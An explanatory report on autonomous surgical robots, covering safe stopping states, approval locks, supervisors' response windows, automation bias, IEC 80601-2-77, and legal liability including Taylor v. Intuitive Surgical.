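When a robot stops, it should enter a safe state, the condition in which stopping does the least harm. For many machines, this means turning off the power. But *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a robot that would collapse without power, so its safe state is standing still and keeping its balance. Turning off a surgical robot can also be unsafe, because it may be holding tissue that would be dangerous to release.

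Suppose a robot has cut halfway through a blood vessel when someone presses the stop button. The safest response is probably to turn off the cutting current and keep gripping the vessel. The robot should also move the cutter away so the surgeon can reach the bleeding, but only if the cutter's path is clear. If the robot freezes instead, the vessel keeps bleeding and the instruments may be in the surgeon's way. If it loses power and its gripper opens, the vessel may slip out of view. If it pulls everything back, it could tear what remains of the vessel wall.

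Surgeons often clamp the kidney's artery while they remove a tumour, which limits bleeding but also cuts off the kidney's blood supply. If the robot stops while the clamp is on, it does no immediate damage, but a long wait may harm the kidney. Releasing the clamp would restore the blood supply but also let the open cut bleed. The robot should therefore hold still, show how long the clamp has been on and alert the surgeon, who can then choose whether to finish by hand or release the clamp.

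The force limit on the aortic robot raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Halting keeps the robot from pushing harder, but if the robot holds its position, the device may still press against the artery wall. Pulling back a little would usually relieve the pressure but could cause damage if the device had caught on something.

Sometimes finishing a movement is safer than interrupting it. For example, if the bowel-stitching robot STAR stopped with its needle halfway through the tissue, the needle would be stuck there. A designer might reasonably let the robot finish the stitch and stop it before the next one.

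Designers need to choose a safe state for each step of the operation. They have to decide separately what happens to the arm, the gripper and the cutting current when the robot stops, and what happens if the power fails. The surgical team also needs tools to continue without the robot and a way to remove its instruments by hand.

### How an override lock could work

The robots above have parts of an override lock, such as a confirm button or a latch. A proposed design for a complete lock would combine these parts in six states, though the details would depend on the operation.

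| State | What the robot may do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Hold its position with the cutting current off, and prepare a plan | It shows the plan for the next step |
| Awaiting approval | Display the plan and check it against live images | The surgeon approves it, rejects it or takes over |
| Approved | Start this step and no other | The step begins, or the approval expires and the robot locks |
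| Running | Carry out the step within its limits | The step ends and the robot locks, or a person or sensor stops it |
| Stopped | Enter the safe state for that step and remain there | The surgeon clears the stop, which locks the robot, or takes over |
| Manual control | Follow the surgeon's movements or keep out of the way | The surgeon hands back control and the robot locks |

Clearing a stop returns the robot to the locked state and does not restart the movement. The robot must then rescan the tissue, and the surgeon must approve a new plan. The same applies after manual control, because the surgeon may have changed the tissue while the robot was not in use.

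Only the operating surgeon, or a deputy the team named before the operation, should be able to approve a step, and each must be able to finish it by hand. Anyone in the room, including a nurse or an awake patient, should be able to stop the robot, but only the surgeon or the deputy should be able to clear the stop.

The supervisor's screen should show the planned path over a live image, along with any nearby nerves, vessels or other structures the robot must avoid. It should also show what has changed since the last plan, how long the step should take, and what the robot will do if someone stops it. If the patient has refused something relevant, the refusal should appear beside the plan. The kidney robot's supervisor could reject bad plans because the screen showed the robot's reconstruction of the kidney. A button labelled only "continue to step 8" would not have made this possible.

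An approval should cover one step and one version of the plan. It should expire if the software changes the plan, if the surgeon leaves the controls or, as with STAR, if the tissue moves too far. It should also expire if the robot has not started within a short time, perhaps 30 seconds, because the sensors may miss a change. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* lists an outdated path as one cause of unauthorised movement. It also lists accidental clicks, so an irreversible cut should require a more deliberate action than a single click.

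If nobody answers, the robot should stay locked, and silence should never count as approval. After a set time it should sound an alarm, and the time should be shorter if waiting could harm the patient. If the surgeon still does not respond, the deputy takes over. An exception might be reasonable for a narrow emergency action that the surgeon authorised in advance, such as keeping pressure on a bleeding vessel.

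Software should also not be able to infer approval from what the surgeon seems about to do. Jia and colleagues apply a similar rule to their humanoid assistant, which may predict that the surgeon will soon need an instrument and prepare for that. But if the handover depends on the surgeon being ready, the robot waits until it has observed that the surgeon is ready or a person has confirmed it. Observation may be enough for passing a tool, but an irreversible cut should require explicit approval.

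### The costs of a lock

Each approval takes time. On one of the kidney models, the robot needed about 10 minutes when the supervisor asked for one new plan and almost 18 minutes when the supervisor asked for eight. The suction cup also lost its grip three times on models of that kidney, which may explain some of the difference. The robot averaged 12 minutes per tumour across all eight tumours, while a surgeon who removed tumours from the same kind of model averaged less than four. Much of the robot's extra time went on moving between scanning and cutting, but any delay would matter in a patient with a clamped artery.

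Frequent approvals can also become a habit. The aortic repair on the silicone models had at least 14 steps. If nearly all of them go well, a surgeon may start clicking as soon as the button appears. The lock then records an approval even though nobody has checked the step. In one way this is worse than having no lock, because the record makes it look as if a person reviewed each step.

One remedy is to require fewer approvals and place them where they matter most. A surgeon could approve a group of easily reversed movements, such as bringing an instrument close to the tissue, and give separate approval just before the robot cuts, clips or opens a graft. But a group of harmless movements can still leave the instrument in a bad position, so the robot would need to lock early if anything unexpected happened during the group.

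A lock is most dangerous when it obstructs the surgical team during an emergency, for example if the patient starts bleeding while the system is waiting for a password, or when the only person authorised to clear a stop has left the room. The lock should therefore restrict only what the robot does on its own. Taking manual control should never require a password, a new scan or a working screen.

Even then, taking over may not be instant. On the robot built by Ge and colleagues, the surgeon's hand control must be within 10 degrees of the instrument's orientation before the two reconnect. This keeps the instrument from jumping, but it adds a small step when the surgeon may be in a hurry. Teams should practise this step and keep hand tools ready in case it fails.

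### When the robot blocks the surgeon

Controls that limit a surgical robot can also limit the surgeon. The software on Ge and colleagues' robot stops all the arms if any two come within 20 mm of each other. The arms never came that close in their tests, in which people moved small objects between pegs. In a real operation, a surgeon might need to bring two arms closer than that to reach a bleeding vessel, and the software would stop them.

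There are good reasons to let the robot block some of the surgeon's movements. A surgeon's hand can slip, and a boundary the surgeon drew calmly before the operation may reflect better judgement than a movement made in a hurry. A rigid boundary is most useful when the surgeon does not realise that anything is wrong.

But the boundary may be wrong because the tissue has moved or a sensor has failed. The surgeon can see the bleeding, while the software may detect only that an instrument has crossed the boundary. If the surgeon cannot override the boundary, a software fault could prevent the only person able to help from treating the patient.

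The better default is for the robot to resist and warn the surgeon at a boundary, but give way if the surgeon deliberately insists, for instance by holding down a second control. This still catches slips, because a surgeon whose hand slips won't also be holding down the second control. The system should record what happened so that the team can later find out whether the surgeon made a mistake or the boundary was set wrongly. Even when the robot gives way, the surgeon may not do something the patient has refused.

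### What IEC 80601-2-77 requires

IEC 80601-2-77 is an international safety standard for surgical robots, first published in 2019. It adds requirements to the general standard for medical electrical equipment. It covers robots with invasive instruments, including da Vinci, ROBODOC and the hair-transplant robot ARTAS, but not the radiosurgery robot CyberKnife, which makes no incision.

The standard uses the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment" instead of "robot". SIST (2021), the Slovenian edition, explains that regulators thought "robot" implied that the machine was performing the surgery. The working group agreed that the equipment only assists the surgeon, who keeps some level of control or supervision. The term, like the FDA's similar one, fits teleoperation better than bone milling, though the standard covers both.

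*Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (Chinzei, 2019) explains the standard's main requirements, based on a draft. Chinzei led the group that wrote the standard. The equipment must not create an unacceptable risk if the robot's control over its instruments deteriorates, or if the information needed for surgery does, for example because the camera image fails. In keyhole surgery, the operator must monitor the robot's movements continuously, and the robot must stop quickly when the operator requests it.

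IEC 80601-2-77 also covers who may watch the robot. The general standard accepts "continuous activation", in which an operator watches the movement and reacts to any danger, as protection against the machine trapping someone. But a surgeon looking at a camera image from inside the patient cannot also watch the arms outside. IEC 80601-2-77 therefore allows an assistant surgeon or a nurse to watch them. Hospitals that rely on this rule should make sure the nurse can reach a stop control and has permission to use it.

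Japan's regulator, the PMDA, adds in *IEC 80601-2-77 Ed.1* that the standard has requirements for the position and speed of instruments and for the risks of using a robot with other equipment. Those equipment risks are relevant to electrosurgery, where the arm and the cutting current may come from separate machines. One annex covers stopping functions, and another gives equations for stopping performance and minimum distances. Both annexes are informative, meaning they offer guidance, not requirements.

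According to Chinzei, the 2019 standard contains no requirements specific to robots with some autonomy, because the field needed more experience before making them mandatory. A manufacturer could therefore probably meet the standard without making the robot wait for approval between steps, though laws on human oversight or an individual regulator might still require this wait.

An amendment followed in 2023, and the combined edition from the IEC (2023) still labels both annexes on stopping as informative. A second edition is in preparation. ISO's *IEC/DIS 80601-2-77* shows that the draft has gone to ISO members for comment, and EVS's *prEN IEC 80601-2-77:2026* (2026), a listing from Estonia's standards body, covers the European version. The new edition could sensibly require a safe state for each automatic step and specify when a surgeon's approval expires.

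## Can a supervising surgeon notice a fault and act in time?

A supervising surgeon can stop a robot in time if it works slowly, it stays well away from anything vital and its mistakes are visible. The supervisor of one experimental kidney robot has at most about three seconds to react. Drivers need almost that long on average to take over an automated car, usually after a warning. Researchers have rarely tested whether surgeons can catch a robot's errors, so most of the evidence comes from volunteers, drivers and pilots. Some faults develop so quickly that only an automatic stop could prevent harm.

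### The response window

An override protects the patient only if:

> time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the robot to stop < time until harm

The kidney robot that Kilmer and colleagues tested on gel models cuts at no more than 2 mm per second and aims to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour. If the tool turned from the planned path straight towards the tumour at top speed, it would arrive in 6 ÷ 2 = 3 seconds. Because the arm starts to stop almost at once, the supervisor has nearly all of that time to notice, decide and act.

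The window shrinks quickly if the robot cuts faster or has less tissue to spare:

| Tissue between tool and tumour | At 1 mm/s | At 2 mm/s | At 5 mm/s | At 10 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 mm | 6 s | 3 s | 1.2 s | 0.6 s |
| 3 mm | 3 s | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.3 s |
| 2.17 mm | 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| 1 mm | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |

The 2.17 mm row comes from the robot's actual results, in which the thinnest point of the margin averaged 2.17 mm across the eight tumours. If the tool had veered inward there, the supervisor would have had about one second to notice and stop it. A surgeon who removed the same kinds of tumour by hand left an average of only 0.57 mm at the thinnest point, but was making the cuts and so did not have to notice a machine's mistake before correcting it.

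Once tissue covers the tumour, the supervisor also has to rely on the robot's reconstruction to locate it. In separate tests on the gel kidneys, the reconstruction placed the tumour's centre about 2 mm from its true position on average. If the tumour is 2 mm closer to the tool than the screen shows, the supervisor has two seconds to act instead of three.

A tool that drifts inward at an angle takes longer to reach the tumour. At 30 degrees to the tumour's surface, it approaches at half its cutting speed, so the supervisor has six seconds to react instead of three. The extra time may not help much, because a slight drift is harder to notice than a sharp turn.

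At higher speeds, the stopping distance uses up part of the margin. At 10 mm per second, the robot that Ge and colleagues built needs 0.72 mm to stop, which leaves 5.28 mm of a 6 mm margin and gives the supervisor about half a second to react. At 100 mm per second it needs 7.76 mm, so it would cross the whole margin even if the supervisor pressed the button the moment the fault began.

Designers can give the surgeon more time to notice a fault and act by slowing the robot or widening the margin around the tumour, but both harm the patient. A slower cut keeps the kidney's artery clamped for longer, and a wider margin removes more healthy tissue. The robot removed about 11.6 cubic centimetres of kidney per tumour, compared with 5.2 for the surgeon.

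### Can people catch a robot's mistakes?

When a robot needs to hand control to a surgeon, it should recognise the problem early, ask for help and give up control safely. When the surgeon initiates the takeover, the robot should yield with as little delay as possible. Nagy and Haidegger note that researchers who automate surgical tasks rarely assess either kind of handover, whereas self-driving car researchers test the interface between person and machine much more often. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, by Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, used a da Vinci research console, but it studied people taking over a vehicle, not an operation.

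The closest experiment to surgical supervision tested a decision people make before the robot moves. In some spinal procedures, software lines up an X-ray taken during the operation with an earlier 3D scan, and the robot uses the result to place a needle. If the alignment is wrong, the needle goes to the wrong place. In *Feeling the Stakes*, Cho, Wu and colleagues asked volunteers from a university to accept or reject such alignments.

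All 21 volunteers practised on six cases in an office. Some then judged six more there, while others judged six more in a mock operating room, where a real robot moved a wire towards a model spine whenever they accepted an alignment. The researchers excluded people whose description of the setting did not match where they had been, which left nine in each group.

The volunteers were right 73% of the time in the mock operating room and 70% of the time in the office, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper reports sensitivity and specificity (the success rates for the two kinds of case) but does not specify whether sensitivity refers to good or bad alignments. Under either definition, the volunteers accepted a substantial share of the bad alignments, 23% or 30% in the mock operating room and 17% or 43% in the office.

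The mock operating room made people try harder. They clicked about twice as often to inspect the images and felt that their decisions mattered more, but their accuracy did not clearly improve. This suggests that telling a supervisor to be careful will not help much if the fault is hard to see. The volunteers were not surgeons and averaged 24 years old, so experts might do better. But the volunteers were checking still images for errors they had been told to expect, which is easier than spotting a rare error during a live operation.

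*Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) describes existing visual tools as insufficient for reliable checking and proposes software that predicts whether an alignment is good and explains why. An explanation could help a surgeon look in the right place, but a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction could also make the error easier to accept.

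The same difficulty arose when the simpler version of the kidney robot cut into three tumours under supervision. The supervisor could not see the tumours' edges, and three seconds to react are of little use without a visible sign that something is wrong.

### What driving and flying suggest

Studies of automated cars offer far more data on response times, but they are only an analogy for surgery. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds across studies, with individual study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, the averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Drivers generally responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when another task occupied their mind.

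A supervisor who needed the average 2.72 seconds would act with just over a quarter of a second left in the kidney robot's three-second window. However, the slower responses are the ones that hurt patients, and an average doesn't show how slow they are. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites work by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency, with a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton argue that researchers should report the whole spread rather than a single figure.

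The fastest safe cutting speed is the margin divided by the supervisor's response time. If a supervisor took 25.7 seconds, as the slowest driver did in a relaxed experiment, the kidney robot would have to cut at about 0.23 mm per second to protect a 6 mm margin, roughly a ninth of its present limit. Nobody would design for the slowest driver, but a designer who used the average response time would be accepting that many responses come too late.

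The comparison with driving is imperfect. A surgeon may only have to press a button, while a driver has to steer, brake and understand the traffic. But drivers in many of these studies are explicitly asked to take over. If the robot does not detect its own error, the surgeon gets no such request and also needs time to notice the fault. A driver can often correct a missed turn, whereas a cut may be permanent.

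A fast response can also be a bad one. Researchers studying automated driving have found that takeover time alone does not show whether a takeover was safe, because safety also depends on how well the driver understands the situation. A surgeon who takes control within a second, without knowing which vessel the robot was holding, could make things worse.

Evidence from flying is mixed on whether people should keep their hands on the controls. In a flight simulator, pilots noticed ice building up slightly sooner when flying by hand than on autopilot, but they noticed an engine failure no sooner. Pilots flying by hand sometimes corrected for a fault without realising they were doing so. On autopilot, they most often discovered the ice because the control column moved. A surgical console could similarly move a handle along with the robot's instrument, so that the surgeon could feel an odd movement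 as well as see it.

### Automation bias and loss of vigilance

One mistake people can make when they supervise a machine that usually works is automation bias, the tendency to trust the machine's output over their own contrary evidence. A surgeon with this bias might see that the planned cut looks too close to the tumour but assume the software is right. Ficuciello and colleagues want surgeons' training to counter this bias explicitly.

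According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency occurs when someone monitors an automated system too rarely and performance suffers as a result. The person may miss a fault, act on bad information or respond too late. Researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices, so experience does not reliably prevent it.

Supervisors are more likely to become complacent when the machine is highly reliable. Suppose a robot makes one dangerous cut in 1,000 and needs about ten cuts per tumour, as the kidney robot did. A surgeon who supervised two operations a week would see a dangerous cut about once a year. After months of watching good cuts, the surgeon would feel safe looking away for a moment, because doing so would nearly always be harmless.

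*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the machine failed more often, but still fewer than when they did the task themselves. Making the robot less reliable would therefore not solve the problem of missed faults. Hospitals could instead show surgeons simulated faults during training, so that they learn what a fault looks like and how often they miss one.

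A surgeon concentrating on one thing can miss another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The risk may be greater with augmented reality, which lays scan images or a planned path over the view of the patient. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* notes that drivers with information projected onto the windscreen were less likely to see pedestrians, and that pilots with head-mounted displays followed their flight path more closely but more often missed critical, unexpected events. A surgeon checking that the robot follows a coloured line marking the planned path could similarly overlook bleeding beside it. The surgeon still needs the line to check the plan.

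*Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* notes that a surgeon at a console typically sits 2 to 5 metres from the patient, with a restricted view and their attention on the operative site. The surgeon may therefore be slow to recognise that the patient is deteriorating, even when the anaesthetic team says so. It may help to use a console that leaves the surgeon's face uncovered, and to have the surgeon always repeat warnings back to confirm they were heard.

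The Vanderbilt patients whom Wu and colleagues interviewed all wanted their surgeon in the room, but a surgeon who has stopped checking gives them little protection.

### Does supervision erode skill?

A surgeon who rarely operates by hand may lose some of the skill needed to recognise a fault or finish the operation. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. A 2025 study reported on four Polish centres after doctors there began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen.

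The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI, which covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, when the doctors were using AI for some patients but not others, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The rate fell by about a fifth, which is a lot for such a short time.

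This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, so changes in the doctors' workload or the mix of patients may have caused some of the fall. The study also involved no robot and measured what doctors noticed rather than how well they handled their instruments, so it does not show that surgeons who supervise robots forget how to cut or stitch.

A supervising surgeon's main job is to notice problems. If doctors look less actively after a few months with a machine that looks for them, a surgeon might become worse at spotting a robot's errors while still being fully able to operate by hand.

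The limited evidence on hand skills is more reassuring. Medical students practised drilling the bone behind the ear in a simulator, some with a navigation system that stopped the drill near a nerve or another protected structure. Those who had trained with the system did not perform measurably worse when they later worked without it. The groups were small, though, and students learning an operation are in a different position from surgeons who have stopped practising one they already knew.

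Ficuciello and colleagues identify a related difficulty with operations on tiny vessels. Few surgeons can do the stitching well, so one reason to automate it is to let less expert surgeons offer the operation. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, those surgeons cannot supervise it properly. The robot would then help most in places where nobody is qualified to supervise it. Training people specifically to supervise might solve this, but Ficuciello and colleagues leave open whether it would. Such training would not give a supervisor the hand skills to finish the stitching if the robot failed.

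### Reaching the patient after the robot stops

Even after the robot stops, the surgical team may not be able to treat the patient immediately. In keyhole surgery, the robot's arms hold instruments that pass through small openings in the patient's body. If the team needs to open the abdomen or restart the heart, it may first have to undock the robot by removing the instruments and moving the arms out of the way.

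*When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) reviews how teams prepare for this. At one institution, emergency undocking of a da Vinci robot took three minutes in the first case and 40 seconds after repeated drills with the actual robot and a mannequin. When the surgeon at the console or the lead anaesthetist said "Emergency undock", each person carried out an assigned task.

Even 40 seconds is more than 13 times the kidney robot's three-second window. A patient losing half a litre of blood a minute would lose about a third of a litre during a 40-second undocking and a litre and a half during a three-minute one. The delay with a real patient could be longer, because a mannequin does not bleed and the instruments may be holding tissue that the team cannot simply release. But the surgeon can sometimes control bleeding by teleoperating the instruments already inside the patient,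 and a surgeon standing beside an open knee does not face the same delay.

Other hospitals have had similar results from practice. After a community hospital introduced a written protocol and repeated simulations, its staff undocked the robot faster and completed more of the essential steps, although they did not report knowing more or feeling more confident. Their confidence was evidently a poor guide to their speed, so a hospital has to measure its undocking time to know it.

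The protocol that reached 40 seconds allowed only two people to order the undocking. That restriction makes sense for removing instruments, because people acting out of order can injure the patient. Applying it to the stop button would be a mistake, because waiting for one of two people to press it could take up all the time available to respond.

### Meaningful human control at each level

Ficuciello and colleagues base their case for meaningful human control on responsibility. A robot has no moral duties, and nobody can sensibly blame or punish it, so people have to oversee what it does and prevent harm. How much time and information they need depends on what the robot does, where in the body it works and how it produces its movements.

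The surgeon's duties consequently change with the level of autonomy. Ficuciello and colleagues use the scale by Yang and colleagues, which puts teleoperation at level 0:

| Level | What the surgeon must do | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Teleoperation | Check that the instruments do what the hands intended | Work at the limit of human precision |
| 1. The robot corrects or constrains movements | Judge each correction and override a wrong one | Boundaries that the software has learned to draw itself, which need more frequent checks |
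| 2. The robot performs a chosen task | Watch without touching the controls and intervene promptly | Soft tissue that moves, and a robot that adapts to it |
| 3. The robot proposes a strategy | Understand the reasons, compare the options and decide in time | Strategies learned from data, especially if the data come from other robots |

This approach is more useful than a blanket rule requiring human supervision, because it shows a hospital what its surgeons need to practise for each kind of robot.

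At level 2 the surgeon has to intervene promptly, but if the tool is 1 mm from a nerve and moving towards it at 2 mm per second, the surgeon has only half a second to do so. Assigning this duty to a more conscientious surgeon would not protect the patient, and the surgeon could be blamed for a failure that nobody could have prevented.

### When an automatic stop protects the patient better

A machine can react much faster than a person to a fault it can measure. For a fault like excessive force, requiring a human to decide first would only add delay. The aortic repair robot, for instance, halted whenever the force on a device passed a set limit, without waiting for the surgeon to see the artery wall bend.

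Recognising a bad movement from its pattern takes longer than measuring force. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) tested software that looks for unsafe gestures and reacted within 1 to 1.5 seconds on average. That would be fast enough for a three-second window, but not reliably for the one second available at the kidney robot's thinnest margins. Accounting for the surgeon's current step made the software more accurate but slower. Newer software may well be faster, but designers would still have to weigh speed against accuracy.

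The kidney robot could in principle check its own position quickly. Capturing an image, picking out the kidney and reconstructing the hidden tumour took about 0.35 seconds in total. But the robot does not make this check during a cut, because the camera sits on the cutting arm and the robot has to change posture between looking and cutting. Kilmer and colleagues suggest adding another arm for the camera, and that the software could automatically request a new plan when its reconstruction is too uncertain.

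A fast check can still be wrong. In the study, leaving out a step that trims unreliable points from the edge of the image raised the average error in the tumour's position from about 2 mm to 13 mm. An automatic stop that used the same faulty reconstruction would let the robot cut into the tumour, because the plan and the check would share the same error. Where possible, the stop should therefore rely on a separate measurement, such as ultrasound or force.

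False alarms are another drawback. Suppose again that one cut in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 95% of dangerous cuts but also stops 2% of safe ones. In 1,000 cuts, it would stop the robot about 20 times for safe cuts and about once for a dangerous one. Twenty short pauses over 100 operations may be acceptable if they prevent one cut into a tumour. But surgeons who learn that nearly every alarm is false may start clearing them without looking, and stopping can itself be harmful at some points in an operation.

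In simulated operations, the navigation system for ear surgery reduced the risk of injury, even for novices, by automatically stopping the drill near protected structures. But the operations took longer, and the novices had a poorer sense of where they were in the patient's anatomy. An automatic stop may therefore make a person less able to deal with the faults it does not catch.

An automatic stop is compatible with meaningful human control because it takes little authority away from the surgeon. The robot stops, and the surgeon decides what happens next. Letting a robot start a treatment without approval, as Ficuciello and colleagues consider for sudden severe bleeding, is a much bigger step. The robot could mistakenly put an instrument into a healthy artery, which is worse than the delay an unnecessary stop usually causes.

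The robot should stop itself for faults that are fast and measurable, and the surgeon should judge plans, unexpected findings and the patient's wishes, preferably before the cut begins. For each fault left to the surgeon, the manufacturer should compare the time available to respond with surgeons' response times in tests, including the slow ones. If the available time is too short, the robot needs to move more slowly, keep a wider margin or stop by itself, because adding "under surgeon supervision" to the instructions does not give the surgeon more time.

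## Who is liable when the robot causes harm and nobody stops it?

The surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer can each be liable for the same injury, but the robot cannot. Not pressing the stop button counts against the surgeon only if an attentive surgeon would have pressed it in time. The manufacturer may still be liable when the button goes unused, and this can also count against a hospital that never trained its staff to use it. Courts have had little chance to apply these rules to robots that act on their own, and the best-known recent lawsuits over AI-guided surgery concern software that advised a surgeon.

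### A cut bile duct

Suppose a robot is removing a patient's gallbladder. The surgeon approves the next step, in which the robot will cut the cystic duct, a short tube that joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct. The robot instead cuts the main bile duct, because the software misidentifies it as the cystic duct. The surgeon is watching and has a stop button within reach, but does not press it in time. The patient needs major surgery to restore the flow of bile from her liver.

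No robot is known to have injured a patient in this way. SRT-H has done this part of the operation, but only on pig gallbladders ex vivo.

In the United States the patient could bring several claims, although the details vary between states:

| Claim | What the patient must prove | How the unused override matters |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon: negligent supervision | The surgeon did less than a competent surgeon would have done, and this caused the injury | Helps the patient if the error was visible for long enough, and otherwise helps the surgeon |
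| Surgeon: lack of informed consent | The surgeon left out a material risk, that risk occurred, and a prudent patient told of it would have refused | Matters little, unless the surgeon had promised to stop any mistake |
| Hospital: poor training, maintenance or selection | The hospital did not take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | Helps the patient if the surgeon had not learned to use the button or the button was faulty |
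| Manufacturer: defective design | The robot was not reasonably safe, and the defect caused the injury | Helps the manufacturer only if a person could realistically have caught the error |
| Manufacturer: failure to warn | The warnings were inadequate, and better ones would probably have prevented the injury | Helps the manufacturer if the surgeon ignored a clear warning about when to stop |

### Claims against the surgeon

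In June 2026, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) published the white paper *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha et al., 2026). It states that the surgeon "remains the final decision-maker in the operating room", even with AI assistance. It also notes that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors must check critical information themselves.

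This view fits software that makes a recommendation better than it fits a robot that cuts. A surgeon who receives bad advice can reject it before anything happens to the patient. In the bile duct case, the surgeon approved cutting the cystic duct, but the robot cut something else. The only decision left to the surgeon was whether to stop the robot, which the surgeon could make only if there was time.

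Suppose the screen outlined the wrong duct for six seconds before the scissors closed. Another surgeon could testify that a competent supervisor would have noticed and stopped the robot. If the wrong outline appeared for only half a second, that testimony would be hard to believe, since drivers need nearly three seconds on average to take over an automated car. The patient would then have to look for an earlier mistake. Surgeons who remove gallbladders by hand learn to clear away the surrounding tissue until they can see exactly which structures lead into the gallbladder before cutting anything. A surgeon who approved the robot's step without that view may have been negligent before the robot moved.

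Carelessness alone is not enough for the patient to win. Even if the surgeon was reading a text message during that half second, the patient would have to show that a surgeon who was watching could have prevented the injury. If she can't, she might still show that a prompt stop would have left a small hole instead of a severed duct, and claim for the difference.

The standard of competent care can change as technology improves. *Surgery is Thinking* (2026) also uses bile duct injury as its example. Surgeons sometimes cut the duct because they misperceive the anatomy, and courts may regard some of these errors as reasonable. If software that helps identify the duct becomes available and a reasonable surgeon would use it, the same error could become negligent. But a surgeon may also be liable for failing to realise that the software was distorting their judgement.

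A surgeon who does stop the robot also takes a legal risk. The patient could be left bleeding, and the patient's lawyer could argue that the robot would have finished safely. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI recommendation. Those experiments concerned advice, but a surgeon who knew of them might hesitate before overriding a robot, and a delay of one second could be enough to injure the patient.

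### Consent and certification

If the surgeon never mentioned the robot, the patient could also claim that she did not give informed consent. This claim may be weaker than it looks, because bile duct injury is a known risk of the manual operation and the surgeon has probably warned her about it. In Germany, the ROBODOC patient's claim failed because the patient had received a similar warning. She would have a better argument if the surgeon had made a promise such as "I can stop it at any moment" and the robot could in fact cut faster than anyone could react.

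Hashimoto and colleagues suggest making disclosure easier to judge by requiring surgeons to be certified in the specific AI tool they use. Certification would cover the tool's known failures, the limits of its performance and when to override it. If an uncertified surgeon did not tell a patient about the missing certification and the patient came to harm, a court could treat this as a breach of informed consent, even if the surgeon had operated competently.

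The published white paper says only that there "may be benefits to considering" such programmes. Hashimoto and colleagues' *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, an earlier version on the SAGES website, recommended them outright.

The proposal would replace an argument about how much experience is enough with a yes-or-no question. In many American states, though, the patient would still have to persuade a court that a prudent person would have refused the operation if told that the surgeon had no certificate. The certificate would also be useful evidence in the bile duct case only if it required something like catching simulated faults in real time, rather than watching a training video.

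### Claims against the hospital

A hospital can be liable for its own mistakes as well as its employees'. According to Hashimoto and colleagues, a hospital must vet an AI system before adopting it, check that it suits the hospital's patients, install necessary updates and stop using it if it performs badly.

The hospital could have breached any of these duties in the bile duct case. It may have bought a robot that its makers had tested only on patients with healthy gallbladders, then used it on patients with inflamed ones. It may have skipped an update that corrected the labelling error. Or it may have let the surgeon supervise the robot after a single demonstration. The patient has to show that the failure caused her injury, so a missed update to the robot's voice commands would not help her.

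The unused override could be important evidence against the hospital. If a nurse saw the scissors moving towards the wrong duct but believed that only the surgeon was allowed to press the stop button, the hospital's own rules kept the nurse from intervening. It could also count against the hospital if the surgeon had never practised an emergency stop on that robot.

The patient may not know who will pay, because the manufacturer and the hospital can divide the risk by contract. Hashimoto and colleagues mention disclaimers and indemnity clauses, in which one party agrees to cover the other's losses. A hospital that signs an indemnity clause could have to pay for a defect it had no way to find.

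### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), from the Washington Supreme Court, is the leading American decision on what a robot's manufacturer must tell a hospital. In September 2008 Dr Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. It was his first unsupervised operation with the robot, after only two overseen by an experienced surgeon. Experts later testified that surgeons do not become confident with the da Vinci until they have done 150 to 250 procedures.

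Intuitive, the manufacturer, had advised surgeons to start with simple cases, to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier surgery on the lower abdomen, and to tilt the patient steeply head-down. Taylor had an index of 39 and had undergone three such operations. Because of his weight, Bildsten did not tilt him steeply. Taylor's rectal wall tore during the operation. He never walked unaided again, and he died about four years later.

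The surgeon and the hospital settled before trial, which left Intuitive as the only defendant. The jury found that Intuitive had adequately warned Bildsten. The Washington Supreme Court set the verdict aside and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot.

Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer fulfils its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The judges held that a doctor does not pass warnings on to the hospital in the same way. The hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot, and it needs to know the risks to set the requirements. Justice Owens compared warning only the doctor to an aircraft manufacturer giving a manual to the pilots but not to the airline.

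The judges also held that strict liability applies to the warnings, so the patient has to prove that the warnings were inadequate, but not that the manufacturer was careless in writing them.

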